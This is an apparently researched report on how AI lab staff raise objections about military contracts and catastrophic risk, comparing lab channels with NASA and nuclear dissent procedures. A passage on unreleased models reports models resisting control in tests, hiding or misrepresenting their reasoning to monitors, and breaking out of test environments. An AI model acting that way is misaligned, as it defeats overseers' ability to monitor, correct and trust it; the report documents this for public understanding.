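Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

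Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each exclusion. On weapons, he argued that current AI is too unreliable to work without human control, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be vital to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

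His second argument is about harm that is legal, which reporting channels handle badly. But Amodei had the power to decide, so he could refuse to sign.

After the refusal, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had previously received. The department then ordered Claude's removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

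Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

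On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

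Despite Amodei's stand, an Anthropic researcher who objects to Claude helping to plan military operations is in much the same position as a counterpart at Google. She disagrees with a lawful decision that her chief executive made and has publicly defended. Amodei opposed two uses, but he said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was very proud of its other work for the military.

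### OpenAI's contract and the staff letter

As Hegseth's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse the demands that Anthropic was refusing. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in. More than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI had signed by 27 February, and the total later approached 900.

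The signatories had identified a problem that no internal channel can fix. If one company refuses a contract alone, it may lose the business to a competitor and leave the military with the same technology. If all the leading labs refuse, the Pentagon has to negotiate. A compliance team at OpenAI cannot make promises for Google, but employees of both companies can at least press their leaders at the same time.

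That night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the contract, which permits use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also stated three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* observes that the first two look like the demands that had ended Anthropic's talks.

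OpenAI said it could enforce these limits because the models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards it controls, and not on devices such as drones. Critics were unconvinced. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the surveillance claim "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof. Their doubts were reasonable, because a contract that permits everything lawful seems to permit the purchase of Americans' data that worried Amodei. OpenAI's filters might detect a request to select a target, but detecting whether a list of names came from foreign intelligence or from a data broker would be harder.

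Within days, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and said the contract would now state that the Pentagon must not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The staff letter and the wider public criticism may both have contributed to this. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

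Kalinowski objected partly to how OpenAI had made the decision, which a Compliance review can examine. But OpenAI announced the deal a day after Anthropic's refusal, so a review could hardly have finished in time.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed in a personal capacity a court brief supporting Anthropic. It was easier for them to publicly support a competitor's refusal than to get their own employers to refuse.

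### Google's Pentagon deal and the DeepMind union

In late April 2026, more than 600 Google employees petitioned Pichai to refuse a classified agreement with the Pentagon. News of the signed contract came out a day after the petition. The contract permits "any lawful government purpose", which Breese reports includes planning missions and aiming weapons. A Google spokeswoman said the company still opposed using AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight", according to a news report reproduced by traeai. That statement would do little to reassure someone who opposes both uses even with oversight.

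Kanchwala reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent months urging tighter restrictions. He resigned because he thought the agreement lacked safeguards against autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Although his job was AI safety, he seems to have had no more influence over the agreement than the petitioners.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on saving energy in electricity grids, wrote to her immediate colleagues about Nimbus in August 2025. She asked to discuss it at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for aggressive language. After the Pentagon agreement, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, and she resigned in October 2026. In the letter quoted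 in Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human". Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that other DeepMind staff told the BBC that month that they had resigned or were leaving over military work.

Some of those who stayed tried to form a union, which would be the first at a frontier lab (Nolan, 2026, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). On 5 May British staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In a ballot of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% had backed the move, though the percentage says little about the many staff who hadn't joined. Particle News' *Google DeepMind staff in UK vote to unionize over military AI deals* lists their demands:

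- an end to American and Israeli military use of Google's AI;
- the return of the weapons and surveillance pledge;
- an independent ethics body;
- a right to refuse work on moral grounds;
- talks on automation that could affect jobs.

Google declined on 20 May to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition in Britain, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a CWU officer said managers had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith from the start. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*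 (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 people.

Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers consider bargaining limited to matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports that view, since recognition imposed by the committee covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. The organisers have also discussed research strikes, but the law protects strikes over working conditions, and a strike over who Google sells to might not qualify. A demand for the right to refuse particular work is more likely to count as a dispute over working conditions than a demand to cancel Nimbus.

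### Petitions, unions and resignations compared

| Action | What changed | How long it lasted | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven petition and resignations, 2018 | Google let the contract lapse and made the weapons pledge | Pledge withdrawn after less than seven years | About a dozen gave up their jobs |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Nothing visible | – | About 50 dismissals, by the organisers' count |
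| Cross-company letter, February 2026 | Perhaps OpenAI's added wording on surveillance | No known reversal | No known punishment |
| Petition against Google's Pentagon deal, April 2026 | Nothing visible | – | No known punishment |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Mediated talks and a possible ballot | Undecided | No known dismissals for joining |
| Liguori's public resignation, October 2026 | Google relaxed its ban on criticism | In force since November 2026 | Her job, and the risk of a lawsuit |
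| Individual objections at Google, 2021–25 | Nothing visible | – | An informal flag for Skaf in 2021; dismissal for the tribunal claimant |

Collective action has a better record than individual reporting, mostly because of Maven. But the comparison is biased against individual reporting, since an engineer who quietly talked a manager out of bidding for a military contract would leave no public trace. It also doesn't separate the method from the circumstances. The Maven petitioners opposed a small contract before it was renewed, whereas the 2026 petitioners opposed a major agreement at the last moment, two months after the government had shown what it might do to a company that refused. Any Google executive who sympathised with them would have had that example in mind.

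Objecting in large numbers gives staff some protection, because a company can fire one person who hands out flyers more easily than 600 who sign a petition. Staff who occupy an office lose much of that protection, because the employer can discipline them for the disruption without mentioning their views.

Concessions that staff win this way can also be reversed. Google executives wrote the weapons pledge and later removed it. A right to refuse work would last longer if a union got it written into individual employment contracts, because Google would then normally need employees' agreement to remove it.

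Liguori won a concession she had not set out to get, on the clause in DeepMind researchers' contracts that banned them from disparaging the company for life. Staff warned that the ban could also silence people worried about AI risks (IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026)). After Liguori broke it publicly, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against former employees who criticise Google, according to Breese. Nimbus and the Pentagon contract remain in place, but anyone who resigns over either of them, or over catastrophic risk, can now explain why with less fear of a lawsuit.

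### Who should decide?

The companies' best argument is that governments, unlike software engineers, are elected. OpenAI says that AI developers must work closely with "the democratic process". Amodei also accepts that the military, not private companies, should make military decisions. The appeals court in Washington took seriously Hegseth's fear that an AI model with too many restrictions could shut down during an operation. A soldier relying on the system would have good reason to want someone accountable to the public to settle in advance whether that could happen.

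The objectors reply that a contract for "any lawful use" leaves the customer largely free to decide how far its own powers extend, and that the law on AI surveillance barely exists. Many of them also cannot vote in the countries concerned. Liguori, for example, is an Italian living in London who objected to contracts with the United States and Israel. Some of the objections concern reliability, which engineers may understand better than ministers do.

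The appeal to democracy is stronger against a company that secretly changes how its product works for the military than against one that openly declines a sale. A government can have every right to buy an AI targeting system without having a right to any particular company's help. The argument is even weaker as a defence of executives, because shareholders and directors, not voters, appointed Pichai and Altman. Executives do need to be able to promise customers a reliable service, which would be hard if each team could cancel a contract. Letting individuals move to other work would interfere with that much less, at least until so many refused that nobody qualified was left.

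## Do objections about catastrophic risk fare better?

Safety researchers have also used petitions and resignations to object to risks that their employers' safety frameworks cover. The labs' written policies do treat catastrophic risk differently from other ethical concerns. At Anthropic, an employee who finds a skipped safety test (concern A) has a much clearer way to raise it than one who thinks a companion feature harms lonely users (concern C). But few of the public objections about catastrophic risk are about skipped tests, and most are complaints that the company is moving too fast. Several people who made that complaint have resigned or lost their jobs, as have critics of advertising and military contracts.

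### Use of the dedicated channels

No frontier lab regularly publishes how many reports its staff make about catastrophic risk, or what happens to them. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally shared some information about the use of its reporting channel during a review with METR, but AIWI cites no figures.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its lapses than about the reports it receives. In 2024, besides the late evaluations and weak testing techniques, it admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to provide a sixfold safety margin mentioned in its earlier policy, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas. Anthropic says it found these lapses by reviewing its own compliance. That is a good sign that the company is willing to admit small failures, but it is no evidence of what happens when an employee reports a large one.

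The current RSP should at least produce better records. Anthropic promises to investigate every report of noncompliance promptly, document it and update the board each quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. Staff can also report to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which fixes much of the weakness in the older arrangement. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly but does not have to tell the public. Outsiders could therefore hear nothing for years and be unable to tell whether the channel works well or nobody uses it.

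Even a published count would be hard to interpret. A low number might mean that staff settle most questions with their managers, or that they don't trust the hotline. AIWI suggests that companies also track the share of anonymous reports as a sign of trust, along with retaliation rates and satisfaction with the process. The first official figures may come from California's Attorney General in 2027.

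The RSP also gives staff a way to disagree when nobody has broken a rule, which may matter more than the hotline. Anthropic shares its full assessments of how dangerous its models are, called Risk Reports, with at least 200 employees and asks for internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive that criticism before they approve a report. They must then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

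No lab has published anything comparable for companion features or military contracts. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous can get her argument to Anthropic's directors without accusing anyone, while the researcher with concern C depends on someone else to pass hers on. This is the best evidence that objections inside the official scope are treated better, though there is no public example of directors changing a decision because of such comments.

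### The departures and the open letter of 2024

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. His subject was within the official safety scope, whereas Ed Newton-Rex's subject at Stability AI was copyright. Both men were senior enough to argue with the decision-makers directly, and both left without having changed their leaders' minds.

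Three weeks after Leike resigned, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a history of the letter. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so they did not observe the boundary that the safety frameworks draw. They asked AI companies to do four things:

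- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism;
- create anonymous ways to report concerns;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

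An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to its anonymous Integrity Line and its new Safety and Security Committee. Google did not answer reporters' questions. Four months later, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which the letter may have helped bring about. The Integrity Line opened in April and OpenAI began to retreat from its restrictive exit agreements in May, both before the letter, so the letter cannot explain either. AIWI also thinks the wider episode influenced California's SB 53 and the federal whistleblower bill. These changes help people who want to warn about AI, as the signatories had asked, but there is no sign that either company changed its plans for a model.

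The named signatories have mostly done well. Nanda still leads a research team at DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Safety researchers who fall out with one lab can often find work at another or at a nonprofit, while people who review ChatGPT's flagged conversations probably get fewer job offers.

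Hirschman's theory predicts the loss that Kokotajlo described to Fortune in August 2024, when he said resignations had sharply reduced the number of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work).

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers, whom it did not name. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the Journal's sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement to CBS News (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it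 says mishandled sensitive information*), OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, and that the company disputes this. All three had posted about AI risk in the weeks before they were dismissed. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Less than three weeks later, the company announced the dismissals.

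As with Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, the timing fits either account. Both could also be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Separating the explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treated staff who shared similar information but said nothing in public, and outspoken staff who had shared nothing.

In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. OpenAI may be harder on safety researchers than on other staff, but safety researchers also work with outside evaluators more often than most lab employees do, which gives them more chances to break a confidentiality rule or be accused of breaking one.

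The three would have gained little legal protection from working on catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not cover disclosures to a private evaluator, even if its staff understand the danger better than the Attorney General's office does. OpenAI investigated how the three had handled information, but there is no public sign that it formally examined the dangers they described.

### Two resignations over pace

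Two days after the announcement, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

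Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that the stakes of each error grow as the technology improves. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

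The News International reports that he blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. He was therefore in much the same position as the researcher with concern C, although OpenAI's safety framework exists to address the subject he raised. An investigation or a Compliance review would probably find nothing wrong.

Safety tests can have more effect than such a complaint. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. Testers' instincts had not been enough to stop the flattering ChatGPT update. But nobody has shown that an employee's objection contributed to the Astra decision.

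Teams that work on catastrophic risk can also be reorganised. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

Anthropic had its own public resignation in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were caught in a race because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

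Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right about how seriously staff took the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. Nolan does not report that either man was punished, and Hubinger was still speaking publicly about the risks later that month.

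People who work on catastrophic risk at Anthropic have a real advantage in being free to write this. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promises not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising "safety concerns", though the promise may not cover critics of its military sales.

But agreement about the danger did not settle Coxon's objection. He was raising a problem Anthropic had already recognized. Marks gave almost the same explanation as Coxon for why the labs keep building: commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

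### Fears about unreleased models

By November the disagreement had extended to unreleased models. Mills based *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

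The sources described models that resist control in internal tests and sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If that is right, reading a model's reasoning, one of the main ways to check its behaviour, is becoming less reliable as models become more capable. Several employees also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

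Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are not a representative sample, since frightened people have more reason than others to call a reporter. Their accounts do show that staff were arguing about the question inside the companies. It is less clear that the companies had a way to resolve it, because a debate on a company's chat platform has no deadline and nobody has to write down an answer.

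OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson thereby accepted one of the critics' main points, which is that a safety process that begins only when a company wants to release a model would miss the risks of using it internally.

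### Signs of influence

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan reports over 1,300 signatories by September. Like the staff letter about the Pentagon, the letter called for joint action that no single lab could deliver through its reporting channel.

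Some executives then took a similar position. Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed the plan. Similar support is hard to find for the objections to pirated books or advertising, where executives mostly defended what they were doing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. He said the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued.

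The delay came four months after the letter, but this doesn't show that the letter caused it. Amodei and his staff had seen the same test results and could have reached the same conclusion on their own. Both companies were also dealing with incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments, and with a reported federal investigation of their safety practices. Nolan writes that the companies' earlier pauses in training to investigate those incidents were partly a response to the growing concern. She also reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

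Anthropic's delay may have little practical effect. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can make a costly concession to worried staff, or sincerely share their worries, without changing the industry's pace much.

### The cases compared

In this table, a formal response means a review, investigation or negotiation about the objection itself. Statements to the press don't count.

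| Objection | Who received it | Formal response | Did a decision change? | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: Leike, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | None known | None known | Resigned |
| Catastrophic and other risks: Right to Warn, 2024 | The public | None known | Perhaps the decision to publish OpenAI's reporting policy | Several joined other AI organisations; Nanda kept his job |
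| Catastrophic risk: Coxon, 2026 | The public | None known | None known | Resigned |
| Catastrophic risk: Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | The public and, reportedly, an outside evaluator | None known | None known | Dismissed, for disputed reasons |
| Catastrophic risk: Robinson, 2026 | The public | None known | None known | Resigned |
| Catastrophic risk: Axios's sources, 2026 | Colleagues and a journalist | None known | Unclear | Stayed anonymous |
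| Catastrophic risk: Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | The US government | None known | Anthropic later delayed training, with no known link | No known punishment |
| Data: Meta's researchers, 2022–23 | Colleagues and lawyers | Legal advice, mostly secret | No | No known punishment |
| Data: Newton-Rex, 2023 | Stability AI's leaders | None known | No | Resigned |
| User harm: ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Managers | None known before release | Yes, after the public noticed | No known punishment |
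| User harm: Beiermeister, 2025–26 | Executives | None known | Yes, later and for several reported reasons | Dismissed, for disputed reasons |
| User harm: Hitzig, 2026 | The public | None known | No | Resigned |
| Military use: Project Maven, 2018 | Google's chief executive | Announcements to staff, but no known review | Yes, though Google later withdrew its pledge | About a dozen resigned |
| Military use: Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Google's managers | None known | No | About 50 dismissed, by the organisers' count |
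| Military use: DeepMind union, 2026 | Google and public labour bodies | Mediated talks | Not so far | No known dismissals for joining |

Nothing in this report suggests that objectors do better when their subject is catastrophic risk. They resign and lose their jobs like other objectors. The clearest reversals, on Maven and on ChatGPT's flattery, both concerned matters outside the official safety scope. Google faced a staff revolt over a small contract, and OpenAI faced ridicule for a product that anybody could try. A warning about a model that only employees have seen is much harder for the public to take up.

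The table also mixes requests of different sizes. Withdrawing one update is a smaller change for a company than revising its whole strategy, and most of the catastrophic-risk objectors asked for something closer to a new strategy. It would be fairer to compare a skipped biological weapons test with a skipped check on an AI companion's effect on teenagers, but no public case allows that comparison.

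### Why the table cannot yield rates

Successful objections tend to stay inside the company, while people whose objections fail have a reason to speak to reporters. If an employee reports a skipped test and her manager runs it the next morning, she has no reason to go to the press. In a single week of February 2026, KFGO, an American radio station, was able to list a resignation over ChatGPT's advertisements, a dismissal after opposition to erotica and an engineer's post about an "existential threat", all from OpenAI. The station would probably not have known about any concerns that OpenAI resolved that week.

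Suppose one lab's channel resolves 97 of the 100 reports it receives in a year, while another lab's receives three and resolves none. If everyone whose report fails goes to the newspapers, the public will read three stories about each lab and won't be able to tell from the stories alone which channel works better.

The distortion probably also differs by subject. Breaches of a safety framework are often easy to correct, so objections to them may be especially likely to be resolved without becoming public. That would make the treatment of catastrophic-risk concerns look worse than it is. The researchers who objected at Meta, by contrast, had not chosen to go public, and their objections came out only through a lawsuit.

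Many failures also stay private. An employee may give up after one conversation, or leave quietly because she fears breaching a confidentiality agreement. So the public cases do not even give a reliable count of the people the labs ignored.

The figures that AIWI wants companies to publish would help, especially if labs broke them down by type of concern. But they would still leave out problems that employees settled directly with their managers, which may account for most of the successes.

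## Would one channel for every concern work better?

A lab could take every concern through one channel, or keep a separate channel for catastrophic risk and use others for the rest. Experience at NASA, in nuclear power and in English hospitals suggests combining the two, so that people can report anything in one place and specialists then handle each kind of concern in its own way. It also suggests that the number of channels matters less than whether someone has to reply to the person who raised the concern.

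### The arguments for each design

Someone who reports a skipped biological weapons test (concern A) needs a reader who understands the test and can act the same day. On a general hotline, the report might wait behind a dispute over expenses, or a screener might not see how serious it is. A separate channel also helps with secrecy, since very few people should read a report that explains how a model helped to design a pathogen. And if staff distrust the person who runs one channel, they can use another.

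With a single channel, the employee doesn't have to classify her concern before she raises it. The engineer who finds pirated books (concern B) may not know whether the problem is legal or ethical, and the researcher who thinks a companion feature makes lonely users dependent on it (concern C) may find that no specialist channel covers her concern. A single channel also makes patterns easier to see. Suppose one team hears that staff skipped a privacy check before a launch, another that they skipped a safety test, and a third that users are getting hurt. Each report may look minor to the team that receives it, but someone who reads all three might realise that the company is putting the launch date ahead of everything else.

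The two sets of arguments mostly concern different stages, since a single channel helps most when an employee first raises a concern and specialists help most after that. Emergency telephone services combine the two. Callers dial one number, and the operator decides whether to send an ambulance or a fire engine. A lab could likewise receive every concern through one channel and then pass each one to the relevant specialists.

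Handling every concern the same way would be a mistake. A formal investigation doesn't suit concern C, and treating every concern as a difference of opinion would be far too lenient toward a manager who had ordered staff to skip a required test. Receiving every concern through one channel is also risky, because one careless or timid person in charge of it can block them all.

### NASA and the right to a decision

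NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as cases where dissent did not reach the right decision-makers. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold might make the rubber seals fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the advice. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died.

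In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, and his colleagues wanted pictures of the wing in orbit to assess the damage. In a case study, NASA (2013) lists emails that managers never answered, heated arguments that led to no action, and confusion over which group owned the issue. NASA also asks whether the engineers should have filed a form called a "chit", which would have forced an official reply. Some of the engineers' messages were ambiguous too. Rocha tried a second route and still got no pictures. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

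Rocha's experience weakens the argument that extra channels protect people. He had several, but nobody who received concerns through them had a clear duty to respond.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture at NASA "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. The board had expected a vigorous safety organisation, since NASA was supposed to have repaired it after the Challenger accident. It recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

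NASA adapted the idea. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe the version at the Goddard Space Flight Center. Alongside the managers who run each project, NASA has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, whose officials report through a separate chain. Anyone who substantially disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent through one of them:

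1. Both sides agree on what the disagreement is about.
2. Each side sets out its view of the risks and consequences.
3. They identify the specific points on which they differ, and a manager decides.
4. If the dissenter still disagrees, she can take the matter up the chain as far as NASA's Administrator.

The technical authority has to guide the dissenter through these steps and record the outcome. Retribution is forbidden.

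A NASA dissenter doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule, and the next manager up must reconsider the decision itself. OpenAI's review of a safety concern mainly checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The NASA procedure is therefore more useful to someone who objects to a decision that executives made knowing the facts. It also ends arguments. Hyde and colleagues say the most common kind of "churn" arises when people keep objecting to a risk that a programme has accepted, but nobody files a dissent to force a resolution. The debates among AI lab staff about unreleased models sound similar.

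The procedure would still need changes before it could handle concern C. NASA expects dissenters to bring data, and data on users' dependence takes months to collect. Management helps find a path for issues outside engineering, safety and health, which have no fixed owner. The dissent must also be "for the good of NASA", though NASA interprets that phrase broadly in its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. A companion can be good for a lab but bad for its users, so a lab that copied the procedure would also have to let staff argue from the users' interests.

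An organisation can also have a good procedure and a bad atmosphere. In June 2024 several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA published its investigation in February 2026. Aerospace America reports that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* quotes a witness who described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage on the technical authorities, the officials who handle dissent. They felt that programme leaders undervalued or ignored them, and one interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother?"

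But the same passage says that a "governance intervention" led to more analysis before NASA decided how to bring the crew home. The capsule returned empty, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX craft. The independent authorities may have been useful even though many people no longer believed anyone was listening.

### Nuclear power

George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, discovered in 1992 that staff were moving all of one reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, which the reactor's licence did not allow. He argued with his managers for more than a year before he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Time magazine put him on its cover in March 1996. That October, with all three Millstone reactors out of service, the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to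 hire an independent third party to oversee it. The first restart was in 1998, and one of the three reactors never restarted.

Many American nuclear plants have an employee concerns programme, an office outside the chain of command for workers who don't want to raise a concern with their manager or have already tried. Its staff look into the concern, protect the worker's identity as far as they can and report back. These programmes concentrate on nuclear safety and retaliation, and usually refer complaints about pay or promotion elsewhere. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages the programmes but does not generally require them. Workers can also go straight to the NRC, whose inspectors ask plant staff whether they feel free to raise problems.

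Those visits may be the part of the nuclear system that AI labs lack most. A company's own survey can find that people trust the hotline, but the company chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers.

The NRC also has a procedure for its own staff, called the differing professional opinion, which covers technical, legal and policy disputes. The employee submits the opinion in writing, and a three-person panel reviews it. One panel member is chosen from names the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official.

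In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the agency's formal dissent process to argue that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The review panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. But he got a reasoned answer from people who had to address his argument, and the NRC published the file, so outsiders could judge the answer.

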